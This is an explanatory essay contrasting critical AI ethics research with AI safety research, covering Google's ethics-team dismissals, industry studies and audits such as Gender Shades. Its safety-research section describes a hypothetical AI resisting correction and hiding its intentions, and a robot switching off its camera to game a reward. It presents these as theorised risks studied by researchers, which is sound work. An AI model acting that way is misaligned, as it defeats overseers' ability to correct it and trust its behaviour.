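# How AI ethics researchers examine the claims of AI companies, and how their work differs from AI safety research

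## Two fields that criticise AI companies, and what each studies

Critical AI ethics researchers study the harms and power relations surrounding AI systems and the firms that make them, and whether claims about those systems and firms are true. They check whether a product does what its maker says, find out who supplied the data, labour and electricity, and ask who profits. AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, unintended behaviour or loss of human control. Researchers in both fields criticise the same few companies and often respond to the same announcement, but they tend to ask different questions about it.

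In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

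An ethics critic would start with how OpenAI measured its progress. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that most of its evidence concerned spending. The critic would then ask who chose the tasks, whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test, how much work employees still do around each task, and whether the word "intern" leads readers to picture a program as a junior colleague.

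A safety researcher might accept the measurement and worry about its consequences. If AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, their abilities could rise faster than anyone's capacity to test and control them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that same weekend of new dangers from the acceleration, urged companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

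Some people ask both sets of questions. Commenting on a similar chart from Anthropic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating research, and that even automated research would not necessarily speed up progress. But he also identified fully autonomous self-improvement, with no people involved, as the point where humans could lose control, and argued that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

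### Where the ethics research came from

Peter Asaro, a media scholar at The New School, described AI ethics in Public Seminar in 2024 as a mix of perspectives and doubted that it was a distinct field. Its oldest strand was philosophical, concerned with whether a programmer could build a machine that makes ethical decisions and whether a sufficiently complex machine might have rights. Another strand came from engineering ethics and concerned software that can kill people when it fails, such as the control systems of aircraft and nuclear plants. Neither strand had much to do with checking what companies say.

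In the 2010s, writers including Cathy O'Neil, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin examined automated systems that treated people differently by race, gender or class, or that imposed harsh policies on the poor. Computer scientists took up the same concern as a technical problem. Asaro gives the example of a program that sets salary offers for new employees by learning from past salaries. Employers have paid women less than men, and women of colour less than white women, so the program reproduces the pattern although nobody instructed it to. Fairness researchers try to detect and reduce such effects. Their main meeting place is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) treated FAccT and AIES, another conference that began that year, as the core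 of the field and found 1,775 papers there up to July 2025.

AI ethics researchers also took questions from other traditions. Civil rights law had long held that a rule can discriminate through its effects, whatever its author intended. Science and technology studies is the sociology of how technical work and social interests shape each other, and it led researchers to ask who chose what a test measures. Labour studies drew their attention to the people who label data for low pay, a subject the linguist Karën Fort and colleagues raised in 2011 in a paper about Amazon's crowdwork platform.

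The field's distrust of company promises also comes from experience. Google published ethical principles for AI during an employee protest over a Pentagon project, and other companies followed. Within a few years there were well over 100 sets of principles, none of them binding. Asaro calls them "ethics washing", an effort to look responsible and so delay real regulation.

### Where the safety research came from

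*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety to two works about machines more capable than any human, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on global risks and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lays out the argument that grew from these works. Häggström, a mathematician, acknowledges being on the safety side.

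One argument in AI safety research starts from the premise that a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking power. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and there is no reason to think it found the maximum. The second premise is that engineers may build such a machine fairly soon. The argument then relies on two theses about what the machine would pursue. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every final goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from change. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and perhaps to hide its intentions until it could resist successfully.

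Häggström concedes that nobody has strictly proved that advanced AI would acquire dangerous goals. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether it would, and about how capable the systems will become. The two theses are about what an agent with fixed goals would have reason to do, and they do not show that a particular training method produces such an agent.

The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering by describing problems that don't require a superintelligence. They wrote about accidents, using a cleaning robot as their running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. They also asked how people can supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how it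 can explore without doing damage, and how it will behave in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

Häggström defines AI safety mainly by its concern with existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is now too narrow. Bo and colleagues note that the field has expanded, partly in response to critics, to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems, including their users. AI safety also has closer ties to industry than AI ethics does. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it, and company laboratories release much of the field's research as preprints and blog posts.

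### The critics, and where they disagree

Timnit Gebru, who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation that does research with affected communities. Gebru previously led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired Gebru in 2020 over a paper on large language models; Google called it a resignation. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, wrote *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and the two host a podcast on AI hype that DAIR carries on its site.

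Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, works on audits, which are systematic tests of a system, dataset or company practice against a stated standard. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, examines the contents of training datasets and founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Sasha Luccioni measured the energy use of AI models while at Hugging Face. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, studies the market power of AI companies. Meredith Whittaker co-founded it after years at Google and became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer by training, joined AI Now as chief AI scientist. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, about AI products that do not work as advertised, and now run a newsletter on the effects of AI.

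The researchers who criticise AI companies do not form a single school. One of them, Bender (2026), rejects the term "artificial intelligence" itself in *Artificial Intelligence*. She says it was a marketing term from the beginning, because John McCarthy and his co-authors needed one name for the varied projects in their 1955 grant proposal. The term now covers protein-structure prediction, face matching, chess programs and chatbots, and she argues that this makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible learner. She is right about most of that list, but her point fits current language models much less well, since a single model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems.

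Narayanan and Kapoor keep the term "AI" and accept that capabilities are rising. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed societies and which nobody treats as a separate species. Narayanan repeated the view in a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, but said it holds only "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improving AI arrives. Some critics find even this position too accommodating. The education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk in November 2026 titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, and in August Bender called the middle ground "untenable" and urged firm resistance to "AI", which she put in quotation marks.

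Gebru criticises the large AI companies but does not object to building technology. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that the giant data centres are not really necessary. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that makes language-revitalisation tools on a small budget.

### Researchers who fit neither label

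Dividing these critics into two fields is a simplification. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives the fullest account of what it leaves out. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training for six months, and ethics researchers attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks. The paper followed this dispute, which hardened the stereotypes that one camp cares only about present social harms and the other only about extinction.

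Some of the differences between the fields are real. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest may be a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. If so, this disagreement partly explains the disputes about funding, urgency and good faith, and evidence about AI agents could shift those disputes. The fields also differ in their values, which no experiment will settle. Safety research leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research leans towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

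But people often mix positions from both fields on other questions, such as whether intelligence can be measured or whether companies benefit from talk of extinction. Members of both groups usually think technology firms take their responsibilities too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. The labels "ethics" and "safety" are also misleading, because biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it harms, and longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people now, is an ethical position.

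The essay gives no count of researchers who fall between the two camps, but Bo and colleagues provide a partial one. They surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, using four categories to include people outside the two fields: 32 respondents chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. Governance specialists therefore made up more than a quarter of the sample. Because the survey recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring the communities together, it probably overstates how comfortable researchers are around people from other fields.

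Accelerationists want AI development to proceed without either field's restraints. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes them as a third group competing to shape policy, alongside existential-risk proponents and critical scholars.

### How a company trains a language model

Many of the disputed claims concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

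The developer first gathers a very large amount of text from websites, books and computer code. Training software runs the model over this text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. The penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which accounts for much of the electricity bill.

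A model at this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. So the company hires people to write good answers and to judge which of two answers is better, then trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. The company also trains more recent models on problems with checkable solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming, by reinforcing whatever led to a correct result. To make an AI agent, developers then connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a code editor and let it work through many steps towards a goal.

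Bender describes language models as systems that model the distribution of word forms and repeatedly output likely next words. This fairly describes the first stage of training but leaves out the later practice on checkable problems, where the reward depends on the answer being correct. The omission matters whenever someone uses the description to predict what a model cannot do. Training also complicates the companies' claims, because a high score may reflect recall if the test questions were already in the training text. Gebru had testing on training data in mind, among other bad habits, when she told Satyanarayana that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy".

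### Five kinds of industry claim

An industry claim is a public statement by an AI company about what its system does, what it costs, what risks it poses or what it will become. These claims fall roughly into five kinds, each of which needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Google's agents built an operating system for $916 | Independent tests on tasks the company did not choose |
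| Understanding | AI will amount to "a country of geniuses" (Amodei) | Experiments that separate reasoning from recall and shortcuts |
| Cost to others | An average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (OpenAI's Sam Altman, 2025) | Energy measurements, dataset records, the testimony of data workers |
| Benefit to society | AI will make workers more productive | Comparisons of people and firms with and without the tool, including their pay |
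| Danger | Faster AI research creates new risks (Pachocki) | Tests for harmful behaviour, incident records, arguments about future systems |

A May 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter discusses the performance claim about Google and why independent evaluation matters. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) cited a study of 25,000 workers in which AI users saved only 3 percent of their time on average. Evidence about AI's benefits needs to be read with its date in mind, and this study is useful for checking what companies were promising then but is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

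Claims of danger are the most unusual kind, since most industries play down the risks of what they sell. Gebru's explanation, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), is that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while they lobby to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Pachocki's appeal doesn't fit this explanation well, because he asked for mandatory rules. But he made it in a blog post as OpenAI's chief scientist, and only the company's lobbying record would show what it wants from legislators.

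## Ethics teams inside companies and the researchers who left them

Outsiders usually lack the information that would settle whether an industry claim is true. From about 2016, several large companies employed researchers who had some of that information, because their job was to look for problems in the companies' own AI systems. Google's Ethical AI team is the best documented of these groups, mainly because of how it ended. Much of what outsiders know about its daily work comes from *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long investigation for the magazine WIRED.

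### What an ethics team does

An internal ethics team's work depends first on access. Its members can try a system and question its engineers before the public sees it, which outside auditors can seldom do. But the team sees only what other teams show it. In September 2020, for example, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams took part, but nobody invited Gebru and Mitchell's team.

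When an ethics team finds a fault, it has to persuade the people responsible for the product to fix it. Google's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to write "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member of the Ethical AI team spoke informally with one of the feature's engineers, more conversations followed, and Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Product teams didn't have to take this kind of advice, and even those that wanted to often had no engineers to spare, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for them.

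The team's tools spread more easily than its advice. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced model cards, short documents that record when a model is accurate and where it tends to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and to sell it only to media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. Google gave up potential revenue by accepting these limits, so the team had some real influence on its decisions.

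Google reviews its researchers' papers before they can submit them to a conference, and reviewers traditionally looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a second check, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers now had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up subjects such as face analysis, political affiliation or bias in Google's own services.

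Google's review of its researchers' papers changed what outsiders could read. One draft discussed recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube users see next. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft included concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, the authors wrote that the systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed every reference to Google products. Reuters found at least three papers for which Google had made requests of this kind. Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so three cases cannot show how common the practice was. But they are a reason to treat a company's published research on its own products as a favourable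 selection.

An ethics team at an AI company can only make recommendations. A product manager can launch a product against the team's advice, and an executive can withhold a paper that reviewers have already approved.

### The dismissals at Google

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the team in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. The group grew to about 12 people, including social scientists, and both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran research manager whom they considered an ally.

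In September 2020 Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so the two wrote a paper with a graduate student and other members of Gebru's team. The paper, now known as "Stochastic Parrots" after a phrase in its title, surveyed existing research on the costs and risks of the models. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told Gebru that he would learn from reading it. Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October, and it was approved a day later, according to Vice.

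A week before Thanksgiving, a vice president named Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November. Kacholia would not say who had objected. She gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it aloud to Gebru but not send it to her. By Gebru's account, the document contained a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded only by asking her to confirm the retraction or the removal of the names.

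On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. The second went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", and described the order to retract the paper as silencing marginalised voices.

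Kacholia answered the next day. She wrote that Google could not agree to the conditions, and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed because parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's account while she was on holiday.

Gebru says that Google fired her. Dean told employees that Google accepted "her decision to resign". The emails fit Gebru's description better, since she had offered conditionally to leave at a later date and Google chose an immediate one, citing her conduct. Google's account rests on the fact that she had raised the possibility of leaving. In her first public statement, which NDTV (2020) reproduced, Gebru said that Dean had fired her for the email to the mailing list. Democracy Now! and others leave out the email when they say that Google fired her for writing a paper.

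Dean wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He also complained that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks.

The complaint about timing is the weakest of these. Gebru's team replied that Google enforced the deadline unevenly, and The Verge (2020) reviewed an internal analysis in which 41 percent of approvals came after it. The objections about missing research are ones a peer reviewer might raise. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias, though the draft argued that these efforts were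 not enough. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors normally fix them by adding citations, as Bender said she was willing to do. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had played a part in Gebru's removal. She wrote a script to search her company email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and private data about other employees. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about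 race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination. Outsiders have not seen the files that would show how serious the breach was.

Dean apologised for the handling of Gebru's exit but not for the decision. Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and told researchers that sensitive projects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. In April, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported Bengio's resignation.

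### Closures at Twitter, Meta and Microsoft

Other companies later broke up their teams, usually without a public quarrel. Twitter's team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, published evidence in 2021 that the site's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it examined. Few companies publish findings like that about their main product. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut the team the following week, when he laid off about half of all staff. He said the layoffs were necessary because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

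Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product team. Meta said the change would bring them closer to the development of its core products.

Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. That March, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. They obtained a recording in which John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team the reorganisation was due to pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and had added people to responsible AI work across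 its product teams.

The companies' reasons are plausible. Twitter was losing money, and an ethicist who sits with the engineers may well catch more faults than one in a separate department. But someone who reports to the head of a product has less freedom to say that the product should not exist. Members of Gebru's team had published papers urging AI researchers to rethink the industry's drive for ever larger scale, and such research is unlikely to be part of a reviewer's job inside a product group.

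### What interview studies found

The Google case could be exceptional, but other researchers have interviewed ethics staff across the industry. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees whose job is to turn a company's principles into practice. They found three beliefs in technology companies that work against this job. Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix, which reduces ethics to checklists and software tools. Belief in meritocracy leads engineers to assume that talented people like themselves can handle ethical questions without outside expertise. Market fundamentalism means that an ethical change has to pay for itself or at least cost little.

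Rakova, Yang and colleagues, including Chowdhury, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many of the organisations acted only after outside pressure such as bad press. It was often unclear who was accountable for a harmful result, and employees' performance targets gave them little reason to spend time preventing one.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. They identified three practical obstacles:

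- Companies organise their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch tends to go unaddressed.
- Managers reward what they can measure, and nobody can easily count harms that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on to get anything done.

Interviewees rarely met open hostility and described engineers as agreeable and keen to help, but without authority or resources the ethics staff often couldn't get their recommendations adopted. Mitchell had told Simonite much the same about her early years at Google, where people appreciated what she said "and then nothing happened". Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals carry the risk, because an employee who wants a change has to argue for it personally, and that the risk is greatest for people from marginalised groups.

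A later study, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), suggests that the agreeable engineers may not be typical. It describes a technology organisation that wanted better templates and checklists for responsible AI. After sitting in on its meetings, the researchers concluded that developers' resistance to using the tools was a bigger problem than the tools themselves. The study covered one organisation and included only five formal interviews, but better forms are unlikely to help if developers won't fill in the existing ones.

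In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies. They found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems, companies had made ethics work more routine, and more companies used toolkits and guidelines. Training and organisational support still lagged behind. Ethics work in industry therefore continued after the closures, and in some respects became more professional.

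Of the 161 studies, however, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so researchers know a good deal about how ethics staff experience their jobs but much less about whether those jobs make products any better. The samples also have a bias that is hard to correct. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The studies may understate the obstacles if the people with the most damaging things to say signed the strictest agreements, or overstate them if frustrated employees were more eager to talk.

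### Where the leavers went

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit from Google. It started with $3.7 million from charitable funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Under DAIR's published research principles, staff begin with the needs of the communities they study and pay people for the knowledge they contribute, even if this slows the work. Hanna, who had worked on Gebru's team at Google, left in early 2022 to become DAIR's director of research.

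DAIR was meant to give researchers another source of funding. Gebru told Simonite that they should have some choice other than being paid by the Defense Department or Google, and in June 2026 she was still arguing, to Satyanarayana, that science needs funding that does not come from corporations or the military. Foundations have preferences too, and a small institute would struggle if it lost the support of more than a few, but they do not sell the products that DAIR criticises.

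Whittaker joined Google in 2006 and was still working there when she co-founded AI Now in 2017. She clashed with management over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, helped organise the November 2018 employee walkout over sexual harassment, and left in 2019. She then worked at AI Now and advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law. She now leads Signal, which belongs to a non-profit foundation and relies on donations, so it does not need to collect data about its users.

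Both women concluded from their time at Google that accountability has to come from outside, but they differ on whether ethics researchers should work in companies at all. In December 2020 Gebru said that they could, if the law protected whistleblowers and somebody supervised the companies. That same month, Whittaker and Hanna argued in *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (WIRED, 2020) that corporate-funded research "can never be divorced from the realities of power". Google's decision to restrict its face-recognition service is some evidence against Whittaker and Hanna's view, unless one thinks Google gave up little by it.

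Gebru has written her own account, *Deep Unlearning*, which its American publisher describes as "part memoir and part manifesto" and lists for release on 16 February 2027. According to Brittle Paper (2026), the book begins with her flight from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 1998 and follows her through Stanford, Apple, Microsoft and Google. On 30 September 2026 she was named one of four recipients of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026), and ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported that the four were chosen from 200 nominations. The award reflects Gebru's standing among people who share her concerns, but has no bearing on whether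 her account of Google is accurate.

### How far to trust an insider

Former employees can report events that no outsider could observe, such as a draft that changed before publication or an order an executive gave in a meeting. The best of this testimony comes with documents. Gebru's email and Dean's are both public, so readers can compare the two accounts without trusting either person. They can also check one of Dean's claims against Google's internal figures on late approvals.

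Insiders know less about motives. Gebru never learned who wrote the criticisms of her paper, and two weeks after leaving she said she was still trying to work out what had happened and did not think it was only about the paper. Simonite couldn't establish who made the decision. Some Google employees thought the company was protecting a profitable technology, while others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI groups that had closer ties to the product teams. One researcher called Gebru's behaviour "very far outside the norm" and said some colleagues avoided certain topics for fear of an argument with her. Gebru agrees that her outspokenness made enemies, but says that as a Black woman she had to speak up. These explanations could all be partly true.

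An insider's experience is also limited to particular companies and years. Gebru was at Microsoft in 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini published evidence that face-analysis products, including Microsoft's, performed far worse on Black women than on white men. A product manager asked her some questions, and her laboratory promoted the press coverage on its homepage. She therefore had very different experiences at two companies within three years. She left Google two years before ChatGPT appeared and has never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. When she tells Duran what those companies' leaders really mean by their warnings, she is interpreting public statements, much as any other informed critic would.

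People who leave a company after a bitter dispute have reasons to remember the worst, and may have more if they are selling a book. Current employees have the opposite incentive. Five of the nine people who wrote the 161-study review work at Microsoft, and one of Ali's co-authors works at Google. A reader should be as suspicious of employees' accounts as of those from people who left, but these affiliations don't discredit the research, which describes plenty of problems.

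In 2026, safety researchers were the ones leaving publicly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

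Robinson's complaint resembles what Gebru said about Google, and the same kind of evidence could test it, such as emails, drafts of the reports, and records of who overruled whom. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and working at Anthropic teaches someone more about current models and the company's precautions than about how the technology will turn out. Gebru argues that AI executives talk about catastrophe because it makes them look like the right people to control the technology. That motive is less plausible for an employee who resigns and says the company cannot be trusted with it.

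## Testing whether a system does what its maker says

An outsider who can buy a product can test it without the company's help. Workado, for example, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that the tool was only 53 percent accurate in an independent test on general text, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

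A full test of a performance claim has five steps:

1. State the claim precisely. "98 percent accurate" might mean that the tool catches 98 percent of AI-written texts, or that 98 percent of the texts it flags are AI-written. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other.
2. Find the conditions on which the claim depends. According to the FTC, the model behind Workado's tool had learned to classify academic writing, but the company sold it for general use.
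3. Test on independent cases, meaning ones the developer neither chose nor used in training.
4. Count the errors separately for each group of people, since a good average can hide a group for whom the product fails.
5. Compare the product with what people would otherwise use. Software that is right 80 percent of the time is a poor buy if an experienced clerk is right 90 percent of the time.

Most published tests do some of these steps well and skip others.

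### Ten ways for an AI product to fail

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that regulators and researchers often forget to ask whether an AI system works at all. They debate whether it is fair or can explain its decisions, and assume the decisions are otherwise sound. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy. An explanation of the decision would have been little use to him, because the decision was wrong.

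"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on a public database of more than 800 AI incidents. It examines 283 of them, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm, and sorts them into ten types.

| Where the fault lies | Type of failure | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Nothing in the data could support the prediction | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a face |
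| The task | The necessary data does not exist in practice | IBM built a cancer-treatment tool on data from invented patients, and it gave unsafe recommendations |
| Engineering | The design neglects one kind of error | Voice recognition marked 97 percent of UK English-language tests as suspicious, and the government began cancelling visas |
| Engineering | Careless implementation | Idaho set disability assistance with a formula whose developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
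| Engineering | No safety feature | A wave of the hand could accidentally switch off Nest's smoke and carbon monoxide alarm |
| After release | Small changes in the input break the system | Google's search answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| After release | Someone attacks it deliberately | Attackers can fool face recognition with 3D-printed masks |
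| After release | People use it in unplanned ways | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face-recognition searches |
| Communication | The company overstates what the product does | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |
| Communication | The company sells it for an unsuitable purpose | Amazon promoted face recognition to police at settings it later said were too loose for police work |

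The type of failure affects what a tester has to look for. Testing the Las Vegas software in a laboratory with good photographs would have missed the problem, and testing ScaleFactor's output could not have revealed who was producing it. If the task is impossible, a better model won't help. Raji and colleagues admit that impossible tasks are the most contestable category, because people disagree on philosophical grounds about what a prediction can be based on.

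The collection can't show how often AI products fail, because it includes only failures that journalists noticed. It better supports the paper's narrower point that these failures differ and need different remedies. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which is mainly about the safety of general-purpose models, reproduced the taxonomy in its chapter on malfunctions.

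Raji and colleagues also criticised other critics for what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated account of its own technology. Disinformation researchers, for instance, had repeated the claim that recommendation software could control how people vote. Raji and colleagues counted fears of losing control of a very capable AI as criti-hype too, because an AI has to work before it can become too capable to control. That objection was reasonable in 2022, but AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures, and assuming that AI does not work is now as risky as assuming that it does.

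### Error rates by group in face analysis

The best-known test of an AI product by outsiders is *Gender Shades* (2018), which Joy Buolamwini published with Gebru, who was then at Microsoft. *Gender Shades* tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, 80 and 86 percent of the people had light skin, so a product could score well on them and still fail for many people with dark skin. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

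They ran the photographs through the products in April and May 2017. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
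| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Microsoft could truthfully have said in 2017 that its product correctly classified 94 percent of these faces, even though it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Breaking the results down by sex or skin tone alone would also have understated the problem, because most of the errors were on darker-skinned women.

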